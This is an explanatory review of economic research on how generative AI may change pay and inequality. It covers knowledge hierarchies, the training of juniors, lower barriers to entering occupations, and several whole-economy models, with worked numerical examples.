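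Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, turn the idea into a wage equation. They add the codified knowledge that AI supplies to the worker's own, and combine the total with the worker's tacit knowledge. A simple case uses the formula from the report-writing example with ρ = −1, meaning that neither kind of knowledge easily replaces the other:

pay = 2·C·T / (C + T)

C is the combined codified knowledge of the worker and the AI, and T is tacit knowledge. In the table, AI adds 12 units to each worker's C.

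| Worker's own knowledge | Pay without AI | Pay with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 codified, 4 tacit | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 8 codified, 4 tacit | 5.3 (+33%) | 6.7 (+4%) |
| 4 codified, 8 tacit | 5.3 (+33%) | 10.7 (+67%) |

Without AI, doubling a worker's knowledge from either schooling or experience raises pay by a third. With AI, extra schooling adds almost nothing because everyone already has access to plenty of codified knowledge. Extra experience is worth twice as much as before. Everyone's pay rises only because the example keeps the price of their work fixed.

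Levy Yeyati and colleagues looked for this pattern in US survey data from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations on the Felten scores with the least exposed quarter, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Before the release, an extra year of schooling went with about 7.5 percent higher pay in the most exposed jobs. Afterward, this premium fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. An extra year of experience became worth about 0.26 points more for someone three years into a career and 0.12 points less for someone 25 years in. Added up over a career, these changes in the value of experience imply that a worker with 18 years' experience gained almost 3 percent relative to a beginner in the same occupation, while a worker with 36 years gained nothing. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that older workers' skills are partly tied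 to routines that AI has replaced.

The schooling result is more reliable than the rise in the value of early experience. With the Eloundou scores, the schooling result holds at 0.42 points, but the rise is much weaker. Firms may also have become choosier about the juniors they keep, which could explain some of the rise. The late-career fall is less certain still, since there are signs of a trend that began before ChatGPT.

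Davis compared 205 occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn new ones. It is under 10 percent for ticket agents and over 100 percent for lawyers. In occupations with no premium, greater exposure to AI went with wage growth 0.28 percentage points below the pre-pandemic trend. In the tenth of occupations with the highest premiums, it went with growth about 0.2 points above the trend. These differences are small, and they are between whole occupations, not individual workers.

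Within a profession, then, this mechanism favours experienced and usually better-paid people over juniors. Its effect across the whole economy is less clear. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) finds that higher-paid workers have more tacit knowledge, which should protect them. But they also have the most schooling, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues find that pay in exposed jobs fell furthest below expected levels for highly schooled workers. A graduate with 15 years' experience earned about 3 percent less than expected. The clearest losers are people in jobs like ticket sales, where experienced workers earn little more than newcomers because there is little to learn on the job.

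All of this assumes that AI can't acquire tacit knowledge, but Autor thinks it can learn such knowledge from examples, much as a person does. Ordinary office work may supply some of those examples. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) includes corrected drafts and logged decisions in the codified material that language models use. A partner who corrects an AI's drafts all year leaves a written record of her judgment, which may make her experience easier to copy.

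### Knowledge hierarchies

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, accept Autor's view and ask what happens to pay when AI has tacit knowledge too. In their model, cognitive workers differ only in the share of problems they can solve. Each worker takes on one problem at a time and, if stuck, asks an expert. Each question takes up the expert's time, whether or not she can answer it. The most knowledgeable people become experts because their knowledge then helps a whole team.

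In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI has a fixed level of knowledge, and firms can run as many copies as they like. They compare AI that can work on problems by itself as well as give advice with AI that can only assist. In their illustrations, the share of problems people can solve is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and each question takes half of an expert's time. If a solved problem is worth $100, their equations give the following pay.

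| | No AI | Works alone, solves 42.5% | Works alone, solves 85% | Only assists, solves 42.5% | Only assists, solves 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | $36 | $27 | $43 | $43 | $85 |
| Most knowledgeable person | $158 | $200 | $200 | $156 | $124 |

An AI that works alone and solves 42.5 percent of problems earns $42.50, so nobody will rent it out for less. Each copy needs help with the other 57.5 percent, so an expert who knows everything can support about 3.5 copies. Together they produce $348, and the copies cost $148 to rent, which leaves the expert with $200. The least knowledgeable person's pay falls by a quarter, because she now competes with a machine that solves more problems than she does, and because the best experts have left to supervise AI, so she gets advice from someone who knows less.

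If AI can instead solve 85 percent of problems, she can take its advice rather than a person's, and she earns more than she did without AI. With these numbers, she starts to come out ahead when AI solves about 71 percent of problems. People in the middle now lose. Someone who can solve exactly 85 percent of problems earned about $100 before and earns $85 after, because an AI copy can replace them perfectly. The top expert still earns $200. She can supervise more copies because a better AI needs fewer answers from her, but each copy costs more.

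AI that can only assist people can't earn anything by itself, so spare copies are free. A person who knows nothing earns $85 with a free AI adviser that is right 85 percent of the time. Experts who used to sell that advice now compete with free AI, and even the best of them loses a fifth of her pay. Total output is lower than it would be with AI that can work alone, because much of the AI goes unused.

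Ide and Talamàs use this to reconcile two sets of findings. In the experiments where novices gained most, people used AI as an assistant, such as software that suggested replies to customer service staff. After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements fell for entry-level office roles and rose for executives, which suggests that employers saw AI as a basic worker.

AI agents push the economy from the case where AI assists people towards the case where it works alone. In the table, when AI solves 85 percent of problems, the least knowledgeable person earns $85 if the AI is an assistant but $43 if it is an equally capable agent. The most knowledgeable person's pay rises from $124 to $200. Once AI can earn money by working alone, its advice is no longer free, and the people who relied on that advice have to pay for it. In fields where a professional must still sign off the work or meet the client,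 the outcome will probably lie between the two cases.

Some agents score about 75 percent on multi-hour professional tasks, which suggests that the advanced case applies in some fields, though a benchmark score is not the same as the share of all problems solved. In the advanced case, the model predicts gains for workers at the top and bottom of the knowledge ranking and losses for those in the middle. The ranking covers cognitive workers across the economy, but not cooks or mechanics.

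The gains depend on the generous assumption that firms in the model can sell any number of solved problems at $100 each, so demand is infinitely elastic. In another case Ide and Talamàs consider, AI has more capacity than there are problems to solve, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. If AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would lose, because no copy of the AI would need their help. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also point out that treating knowledge as a single quantity implies that an assisting AI should reduce the value of experience throughout a career. This fits their late-career result but not the early-career rise.

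### How juniors pay for their training

The hierarchy model takes each person's knowledge as given, but most experts start as juniors who learn from other experts. Garicano and Rayo model this training in *Training in the Age of AI*. Juniors usually can't afford to buy training, so they get it by doing routine work for less than it is worth to the firm. AI now does much of that work almost for free, which leaves juniors with less to offer in exchange. But AI can also make a trained person far more productive, which gives the firm more reason to train one.

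Garicano and Rayo show that training stays at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than about 2.72 times (Euler's number) as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Suppose AI alone does work worth $60 an hour, and a trained lawyer using it produces $240. The ratio is 4, so training is still worthwhile. If a new model raises these figures to $120 and $300, the ratio drops to 2.5. The lawyer is more productive, but firms may no longer find it worthwhile to train her successor. Below the threshold, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions one remedy, which is for juniors to accept lower pay for a long time after their training.

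Automating entry-level work would hurt the lowest earners in a profession first, before they have had the chance to become high earners. People who are already experts may benefit, at least for a while. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models this kind of automation and finds that it raises the income of current experts relative to novices. It finds that automation also slows the transfer of tacit knowledge, which novices can acquire only by working alongside people who have it.

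## What happens to pay when AI lets more people do a job?

Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick, life-or-death decisions to prevent collisions. In 2022 the median US controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Autor (2024) attributes the difference to expertise: most controllers could fill in for a crossing guard, but a crossing guard would need years of training to direct aircraft. Part of a controller's pay therefore reflects how few people can do the job. A tool that let crossing guards direct aircraft would lower controllers' pay, even if it automated none of their tasks and demand for controllers stayed the same.

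The displacement and productivity effects change how much labour employers want. A lower expertise requirement increases the number of workers who can supply that labour, because people need less knowledge, training or credentials to enter the occupation. Nearly all research on this compares whole occupations, so it covers the pay gap between lawyers and clerks rather than pay differences among lawyers.

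### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) built a theory of pay on two assumptions. First, expertise is hierarchical, so anyone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. Second, tasks come in bundles, so each worker in an occupation must do every task that machines haven't taken over. For example, an engineer files her own expense claim because only she knows why she spent the money. In the older task framework, a firm could give the claim to whoever files claims most cheaply.

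When a job is a bundle of tasks, the effect of automation depends on which tasks disappear. If software takes over an occupation's easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and the number of jobs falls. If software takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and the number of jobs rises.

Between 1980 and 2018, computers automated much of the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving that takes specialised knowledge. Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took the most training, such as flagging goods priced below the government support price, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Their pay fell from $14.30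 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. The two jobs could easily have received the same score for exposure to automation.

Those averages describe whoever held the job in each year. Some of the accounting clerks' gain probably came from less skilled clerks leaving, so a clerk who stayed for all 38 years didn't necessarily get a 39 percent raise. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge a simpler possible explanation for the clerks' falling numbers, which is that businesses may not have bought much more bookkeeping when it became cheaper. The theory rules this out by assuming a demand elasticity above one, which is doubtful for bookkeeping. The inventory clerks are better evidence for the theory, because a fall in demand would have lowered both their numbers and their pay.

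To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson used word frequencies to measure how much expertise a task takes, rather than judging it themselves. A rare word that appears mainly in one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, is probably a sign of specialised knowledge. They then compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each of 303 US occupations had lost, kept or gained. Pay fell relative to the average in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and rose in those that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones.

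The employment results help separate this mechanism from ordinary changes in demand. Pay and employment both rose in occupations that gained tasks, as expected if employers wanted more of their work. Where the remaining tasks became more expert, pay rose but employment fell, which would happen if fewer people could do the work. This mechanism could also explain why routine jobs shrank for decades without a consistent fall in pay, because routine work was the hard part of some jobs and the easy part of others.

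### Productivity against scarcity

Older software mostly took over tasks. Generative AI can also help a less-trained person do a task, much as satellite navigation lets someone drive a taxi without knowing the city. A nurse practitioner might do part of a diagnosis that once required a doctor, and a paralegal might draft documents that once required a lawyer. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) think this could open up exclusive occupations such as law and medicine to more people. They also warn that AI could make a few people's expertise more valuable and most people's less valuable, and they expect both to happen to some extent.

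Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, combine this with the productivity effect. For small changes, their model gives

change in pay ≈ [(σ − 1) · P − E] / (σ + ε)

P is the share of working time that AI saves. E is the number of newly qualified people who would enter the occupation at the old wage, as a share of its current workforce. σ is the demand elasticity, and ε is the percentage by which labour supply to the occupation rises when its pay rises by one percent. If E is zero and ε is 1, this formula becomes the tax-return formula for a small time saving. The new term, E, always lowers pay.

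Hosseini and Lichtinger use a σ of 5 and estimate an average time saving, P, of 17 percent across occupations. If ε is 1, that saving raises pay by about 11 percent when nobody new enters and by about 7 percent when entrants equal a quarter of the workforce. Entrants would have to equal 68 percent of the workforce to cancel the gain.

### Scoring 19,265 tasks

To estimate entry, Hosseini and Lichtinger asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate the expertise that each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks requires, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model also estimated how long a typical adult would need to train for each task. The median training time was about a week for tasks rated 1, four months for tasks rated 3, a year for those rated 4 and five years for those rated 5. An occupation's training requirement is the average training time of its tasks, with core tasks counting double. The average requirement across the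 923 occupations is 9.6 months.

AI then changes the requirement in two ways. If AI can do at least 80 percent of a task, that task drops out of the job, which removes 21 percent of all tasks. GPT-5.2 re-rated the remaining tasks, assuming the worker has a capable AI assistant. With the assistant, the share of all tasks rated 4 falls from 30 percent to 8 percent, and the share rated 1 rises from 6 percent to 23 percent.

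A hypothetical job has three equally important tasks that take 1, 4 and 12 months to learn, an average of 5.7 months. If AI automates the easiest task, the average rises to 8 months and the job becomes harder to enter, as happened with the accounting clerks. But if AI also makes the other two tasks one step easier, they take 1 and 4 months to learn, and the average falls to 2.5. In the full data, assistance also has a larger effect than automation, so AI lowers the learning time required for most occupations.

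Finally, Hosseini and Lichtinger count the workers whose expertise lies between an occupation's old requirement and its new one. They assume that each worker has exactly the expertise their current job requires, because surveys don't record expertise in months. A barista with a law degree therefore counts as having a barista's expertise. They got similar results when they used workers' education instead. For the average occupation, 11 percent of the US workforce becomes qualified.

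The share of workers who newly qualify for a job varies a lot between occupations with the same exposure to AI. AI could automate roughly 30 percent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these include relatively expert tasks such as grading, and many workers have training just short of what the job requires, so almost 30 percent of the workforce becomes newly qualified. For aerospace engineers, AI takes over documentation and record-keeping. Few people are close to qualifying for the harder work that remains, so the share who newly qualify is near zero.

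These ratings depend on GPT-5.2's judgement. Its ratings of the expertise needed without AI closely match those of other leading models, and they track each occupation's education, experience and pay. The ratings with an AI assistant are much harder to check, because people are only beginning to work that way. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared them with records of how people use Claude. People tended to delegate the tasks rated as automatable and to ask for explanations on those rated as needing less expertise with an assistant. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of task, but not the estimate of how much training an assistant saves.

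The productivity calculation weights the 2023 Eloundou scores by each task's frequency and importance, then halves the result to be cautious. Because these scores reflect 2023 systems while the entry effects are based on a later model, the estimates probably understate productivity gains.

### Effects at each wage level

Hosseini and Lichtinger put both effects into a general equilibrium model of the US economy, in which workers can move to any occupation they qualify for. In the table, all workers earn the average pay of their occupation. Inequality is the variance of log wages, a standard measure that is zero when everyone earns the same. The other columns compare wages at the 90th percentile with the median, and the median with the 10th percentile.

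| | Inequality | 90th percentile ÷ median | Median ÷ 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 2.08 | 1.52 |
| Easier entry only | 0.187 | 1.95 | 1.48 |
| Productivity gains only | 0.253 | 2.36 | 1.65 |
| Both | 0.230 | 2.20 | 1.57 |

Easier entry by itself reduces inequality by 7 percent, and productivity gains by themselves raise it by 26 percent. Together they raise it by 14 percent.

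AI saves little time in low-wage occupations, but pay there rises slightly because some workers leave for better jobs and employers have to compete for those who stay.

AI saves workers in upper-middle occupations a lot of time, and they would gain considerably from that alone. But it also makes them much less scarce, because many other workers have almost enough training to do their jobs. The number of people who newly qualify for an occupation rises with the expertise it requires up to roughly the 90th percentile, then drops steeply. At the very top, AI may cut the required training by years, but hardly anyone is close enough to qualify even then. The best-paid occupations therefore keep almost all of their productivity gains and gain the most overall.

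The net rise in inequality is the least certain part of this. In the formula, a smaller σ weakens the productivity gain and strengthens the effect of entry. With entrants equal to a quarter of the workforce and a 17 percent time saving, pay rises by about 7 percent if σ is 5 and falls by about 7 percent if σ is 1.5. Estimates of how easily employers substitute between skilled and unskilled workers usually lie between 1.4 and 2. A higher number makes sense for narrow occupations, since a client can replace an accountant's work with a financial adviser's more easily than with a cleaner's, but nobody has measured it well. Hosseini and Lichtinger also estimated the two effects directly from the relationship between expertise and each occupation's gains, and found the productivity effect only slightly larger than the entry effect. A modest change in the assumptions could therefore reverse the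 net result. In another estimated model, by Althoff and Reichardt (2026), productivity gains are roughly equal across wage levels.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model also leaves out displacement, so firms use AI to save workers time but never to replace them. When they added displacement in an extension, its effect on inequality ranged from a strong increase to a decrease, depending on assumptions that current data can't settle. The omission matters most for low-paid cognitive workers. The model groups clerks with shop assistants and warehouse workers, and all of them gain when colleagues leave for better jobs. But AI can do far more of a clerk's work than a warehouse worker's, so clerks could lose more from falling demand than they gain from colleagues leaving.

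### How fast workers can move

In a model with a single scale of expertise, a nurse can become a lawyer as easily as a doctor, provided the two jobs require equal expertise. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore built a second model with a separate retraining time for every move between 94 groups of occupations. They used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5 Nano, to estimate these times with and without AI. The average estimate falls from 1.15 years without AI to 0.89 with it. The estimates correlate only moderately (0.49) with a measure that Hosseini and Lichtinger built from the skill and knowledge gaps between occupations in O\*NET. The second model also matches how often US workers leave each occupation and which ones they enter.

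This version contains only the entry effect, with no productivity gains. Inequality between occupations falls by 8.7 percent in the long run. Half of the fall happens within five years, 80 percent within nine years, and nearly all of it within about 25.

The number of lawyers more than doubles, and their pay falls by about a sixth. Computer occupations gain 1.9 million workers, and pay there falls by about 7 percent. Pay barely changes for the group that includes doctors and nurses. Shops, warehouses and restaurants lose workers, and pay there rises by about 5 percent. These figures understate the gains for people who start in low-paid work, because someone who moves from a shop to a programming job is better off even though programmers' pay has fallen.

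The lawyers' result also shows a weakness in the model. It measures how hard an occupation is to enter by multiplying the retraining time by a fixed number that captures other barriers, such as licences. If AI cuts the retraining time by a quarter, the licensing barrier also falls by a quarter in the model. But a US state that requires a law degree and a bar exam will still require them when AI makes legal work easier to learn. Entry into licensed professions will probably be slower than the model predicts, unless governments change the rules. Programmers don't face this barrier because they don't need a licence.

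The nine years also start on the day everyone gets access to AI and retraining becomes faster. Hosseini and Lichtinger do not model adoption. If employers take several years to trust a less-trained person with an AI assistant, those years add to the nine.

### Job advertisements since ChatGPT

Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London and Daniel Carey tested part of this theory on hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. They compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Advertisements fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations where AI could automate many tasks. Pay rose where AI could take over the easy part of the job, as with a human resources specialist who no longer does the paperwork and spends that time on difficult disputes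 between staff. It fell where AI could do the expert part, as with junior software engineers.

The rise in pay was slight over the first two and a half years, according to Steele and Cruz. The fall is less clear, because Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the same study as finding only that pay did not rise where AI lowered the expertise requirement. Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, quotes Klein Teeselink calling this "early evidence" from a comparison between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks. Such a comparison shows that advertised pay grew faster for human resources specialists than for junior engineers, but not whether the engineers' pay fell. The result would be the same if the specialists gained 2 percent and the engineers nothing, or if the specialists gained nothing and the engineers lost 2 percent.

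The study supports the part of the theory about automation, in which pay depends on whether AI removes easy or hard tasks. It does not test whether AI assistance lets less-trained people enter an occupation, the effect that drives most of Hosseini and Lichtinger's results. The most direct evidence they cite for that effect is a 2026 study by de Souza, which found that AI in production work in Brazil increased the employment of young and low-skilled workers by helping them with complex tasks. This finding is encouraging for the theory, but factory work in Brazil is very different from law or accounting in the United States.

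Falling pay is also weak evidence that a job has become easier to enter unless employment rises at the same time, as it did for inventory clerks. Pay for junior engineers would fall if employers wanted fewer of them. Other research points towards weaker demand for juniors. For example, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that hiring of young workers fell most at firms that adopted generative AI. These occupations could still be getting easier to enter, with falling demand outweighing the effect on employment. To separate the two, researchers would need to know whether people from other backgrounds are taking a larger share of the remaining jobs.

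Some of the fall in advertisements may have nothing to do with what AI can do today. Countries with strict employment protection had larger falls, and Klein Teeselink and Carey suggest that firms there avoid hiring people they may not need in a few years and could not easily dismiss. Remote work is another possible cause, because the jobs people can do from home are also the ones AI can help with. In UK data, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between a job's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work, and that advertisements for exposed jobs had started to shift before ChatGPT. Remote work is less likely to explain Klein Teeselink and Carey's pay result than their hiring result, because the pay result compares jobs with equal exposure, which are probably about equally suited to remote work.

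### New tasks and new boundaries between jobs

All of these predictions assume that the tasks in each job stay the same. An accounting clerk gains from losing the easy tasks only if the firm keeps the hard ones in her job. The firm might instead give them to its accountants, who already have the expertise, and employ no clerks. AI may make it easier to split up jobs than older software did, because an AI agent can pass work between people with little effort.

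New tasks have the opposite effect on pay, because few people can do them at first. Autor and three co-authors found that new kinds of work pay more than existing ones because the expertise they require is scarce, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of US workers had jobs that had not existed before 1970. If AI creates work like this in law or software, it could restore some of the scarcity that easier entry removes, though the workers with the scarce skills would probably be different people.

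## What do models of the whole economy predict for low and high earners?

Suppose AI can do half of a bookkeeper's tasks. Her exposure score is one half, but her pay depends on how firms and workers respond. Small firms may buy more bookkeeping because it is cheaper, some bookkeepers leave for other jobs, and other people enter because AI has made the work easier to learn. Workers also gain some skills and lose others over the years. A general equilibrium model calculates all these changes together, finding the wages at which every job has as many willing workers as employers want. The BIS simulation of core and side skills left out all of these changes.

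### Three elasticities

The simplest recent model extends the tax-return example from one service to the whole economy. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, divide US private-sector workers into nine occupations, from management to machine operation, and into 270 groups defined by sex, education, age and region. Each occupation makes its own product with labour and machines, and AI makes the machines more productive. People in the same group have different talents, and each takes the job that pays them best.

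For a single group of workers, Carpena and Galle reduce the outcome to one formula for any two occupations:

gap in wage growth = (σ − ψ) / (κ + σ − 1) · gap in cost growth

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, and ψ is the demand elasticity. κ measures worker mobility, and is high when people switch jobs easily and 1 when they effectively can't. If σ is larger than ψ, firms replace workers faster than customers buy more, so pay in the occupation where AI cuts costs falls relative to pay in other occupations. If ψ is larger, pay there rises relative to other occupations. Mobility affects only the size of the pay gap.

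Suppose AI cuts one occupation's costs by 10 percent relative to another's, and ψ is 1.34, the value Carpena and Galle use. Pay in the first occupation then changes relative to pay in the second as follows.

| | Stuck (κ = 1) | Some mobility (κ = 3) | High mobility (κ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to swap for labour (σ = 0.9) | +5.3% | +1.6% | +0.5% |
| AI is easy to swap for labour (σ = 2.5) | −4.8% | −2.7% | −1.1% |

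Carpena and Galle estimated mobility from US census data for 2000 to 2007, when trade and computers were moving people between jobs. Workers over 46 were much less mobile than those under 33, especially between routine and non-routine work, although the estimates are imprecise. Nobody has measured σ for language models, so Carpena and Galle assumed a range from 0.9 to 3 and placed each occupation in it by how often people let Claude do the occupation's tasks outright. For the size of the AI shock, they started from an experiment in which management consultants worked 25.1 percent faster with GPT-4 and scaled that gain by each occupation's exposure, so the forecast describes the AI of 2023.

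In the model, real wages rise in all nine occupations. They rise by 3.5 percent for scientific technicians and about 3.6 percent in administrative services, the two most exposed occupations, where AI replaces people fairly easily. They rise by 4.6 percent for machine operators and 4.8 percent for mechanics and transport workers. The gaps stay small because workers move to other occupations, which holds down pay there. Scientific technicians' share of employment, for example, falls by 2.5 percent.

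Carpena and Galle then let working hours and the employment rate adjust. Real income rises by 8.75 percent, about half of it from higher hourly pay. High-school dropouts gain 9.3 percent and people with postgraduate degrees about 8.6 percent. Groups with lower incomes tend to gain more, but initial income explains only about 7 percent of the differences in gains between groups. Gains across the 270 groups range from 8.1 to 9.5 percent, so close together that a slightly different value of σ could reorder them.

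The estimate of equal gains depends heavily on how easily workers can change occupations. In *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a research summary from the Berlin institute RFBerlin, Carpena and Galle explain that if moving were much harder, pay could fall in some occupations even while the economy as a whole gained. The model also compares group averages, so it can't show what happens to the top 1 percent, or how the effects differ between a lawyer and an office manager of the same sex, age band, region and education level.

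### Winners and losers in the same job

Nine occupations are too few to show why two people at neighbouring desks might fare differently. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give every worker a separate skill for each of 38 kinds of task, such as processing records or advising clients. Occupations are bundles of these tasks, as in Autor and Thompson's theory. Pay then depends on how good a person is at each task and how much of the job it takes up:

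log wage = occupation's pay level + sum of (share of time on task × skill at task)

Suppose two administrators, Ann and Ben, spend 40 percent of their time processing records, 40 percent dealing with customers and 20 percent coordinating colleagues. Their jobs have the same AI exposure score. Someone who is average at all three tasks earns $30 an hour. Ann is 65 percent more productive than average at records and average at the rest, so she earns $36.65. Ben is average at records but 35 percent more productive than average at the other two tasks, so he earns $35.92. If AI takes over the records, both spend all their time on the other two tasks. Ann's pay falls by 18 percent to $30, and Ben's rises by 13 percent to $40.50.

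The example leaves out changes in prices and in the occupation's general pay level, which the full model includes.

Nobody records how good each American is at 38 kinds of task, so Freund and Mann inferred it from careers in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), which has followed the jobs and wages of one generation of Americans for decades. An August 2025 draft explains the method with two occupations. Software engineers code, and economists both code and write. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their pay as an economist then indicates how well they write. People's choice of job also helps, because an economist who could have earned more as an engineer would probably have become one.

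The time shares are less certain because they come from typical time diaries that Freund and Mann had a language model write for each occupation. But the estimated model reproduces the known growth in the pay premium for social skills since 2000.

To model AI, Freund and Mann used the Eloundou group's ratings of which tasks a language model could fully automate. If the ratings mark 30 percent of the tasks in a category as automatable, machines take over 30 percent of that work in the model. Workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, because AI takes over side work and leaves them more time for what they do best. Workers in highly exposed occupations lose on average, because AI takes over the work that drew them to the job. The biggest individual gains and losses are among people who stay in highly exposed jobs. The losers stay because the other jobs they could do have lost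 value too. For example, a record clerk's next-best job probably also involves records. In the 2025 draft, the people who lost most were leaving their occupations, so this part of the result differs between versions of the model.

People who move into highly exposed jobs tend to gain. Someone who is good with customers but slow at paperwork might have avoided office work before, and AI removes that obstacle by doing the paperwork. Entry becomes easier here because AI automates a task, while the remaining tasks are as hard as before.

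Freund and Mann find that, across the whole economy, low earners gain slightly more than high earners, with average changes at every wage percentile between roughly −1 and +3 percent. Low earners gain more because AI lowers the value of analytical skills, which are most common among high earners, and raises the value of social skills and skilled manual work. This advantage disappears when Freund and Mann hold the mix of tasks in each job fixed. Automating a different set of tasks could favour high earners.

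The average gain is small partly because the AI in this scenario is assumed to be only just productive enough for firms to use, which is known as so-so automation.

### AI that makes tasks easier

In both of these models, AI does work that people used to do. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) also model what they call simplification, in which workers still do a task but AI lowers the skill it requires.

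A worker in their model has five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Workers' skills and tasks' requirements are both rated from 1 to 7. Higher skills make a worker more productive at everything, but she is less productive at tasks that are too hard for her. If she is d steps short of the requirement in one skill, her productivity is multiplied by e^(−0.044·d²). Since d is squared, the penalty grows quickly, so AI that makes a task one step easier helps the least qualified most.

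| Steps short before AI | Productivity before AI, relative to a qualified person | Productivity once the task is one step easier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, people also learn from tasks that are somewhat too hard for them, so they learn less when tasks are simplified. Changing occupation costs a worker the equivalent of 29 percent of her wage. Althoff and Reichardt, too, based their estimates on the NLSY79, using aptitude tests that its members took when they were young. Both models rest on the careers of the same generation, so their agreement that low earners gain more is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data sets.

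To estimate AI's effects, they asked several language models to rate 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25 percent of working time on average, can automate 22 percent of tasks, and most often makes a task one step easier. Under rapid progress, it can automate 37 percent. The main results use the ratings of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model. Two human experts checked the skill ratings for one occupation, economists, and agreed with the language models about as much as they agreed with each other.

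Average wages rise by 27.6 percent in the moderate scenario. The gains are largest at the bottom and almost zero at the 99th percentile. The 90–10 ratio, the 90th-percentile wage divided by the 10th-percentile wage, falls by 24 percent in the model, from 2.96 to about 2.25. It falls by 13 percent under slow progress and by 33 percent under rapid progress. These figures compare an economy without AI to one that has fully adjusted to it, so the gains would arrive over decades.

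Time savings alone raise average wages by 22 percent, and automation alone raises them by 8 percent. Neither changes inequality much. Simplification alone lowers average wages by 3 percent because people learn less, but it accounts for all of the fall in inequality, and without it inequality would rise slightly.

Average pay falls furthest in architecture and engineering and in the life, physical and social sciences, the fields where employment also grows most. The November 2025 draft of the paper also listed executives among those whose average pay falls. Some of the fall comes from less skilled people becoming engineers and lowering the average. Engineering degrees still gain value relative to other degrees, because mathematical and manual skills keep more of their value than verbal ones. Law, philosophy and political science degrees lose value.

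Clerks, by contrast, mostly lose jobs rather than relative pay. Simplification barely affects telemarketers, for example, but AI can do all 12 of their tasks, so their employment falls while their relative pay stays about the same. Total wages paid in office and administrative support fall, even though average pay across the economy rises by more than a quarter.

Althoff and Reichardt offer some evidence that AI is already simplifying jobs. They applied Autor and Thompson's word-frequency measure of expertise to job advertisements, and compared occupations with higher and lower ratings for expected simplification by AI. Required expertise moved together in the two groups until 2022. By early 2026, it had fallen by an extra 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. However, employers might have started writing advertisements with AI, which could change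 the vocabulary without changing the jobs.

Radiology also fits the pattern. Between 2016 and 2024, as hospitals adopted AI tools for reading scans, the number of US radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers. Their pay grew more slowly than average. But an ageing population also needs more scans, so the growth in jobs may have had little to do with AI.

The average wage gain of 27.6 percent is calculated as if using AI cost workers and firms nothing. Althoff and Reichardt also estimated adoption costs from 2024 surveys of who uses AI at work. These costs range from 22 percent of a worker's output for the fastest learners to 28 percent for the slowest. Including them shrinks the average wage gain to 0.3 percent, though the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent. With almost no average gain, a narrowing that large probably means that pay falls for many higher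 earners. The costs should fall as AI gets easier to use, so 0.3 percent is a cautious estimate.

### Why the predictions differ

Hosseini and Lichtinger's model of entry barriers, which also covers the whole economy, is the only one of the four that predicts higher inequality.

| Model | What AI does | How it ranks workers | Effect at the bottom | Effect at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpena and Galle | Makes machines in each occupation more productive | Average income of 270 groups | Income up 9.3% for high-school dropouts | Income up about 8.6% for postgraduates |
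| Freund and Mann | Takes over tasks, so workers spend more time on the rest | Individual pay across the economy | Slightly better than average | Slightly worse than average |
| Althoff and Reichardt, moderate progress | Saves time, takes over tasks and makes tasks easier | Individual pay across the economy | Largest gains | Almost no gain at the 99th percentile |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Saves time and makes occupations easier to enter | Average pay of each occupation | Slight gain | Largest gains |

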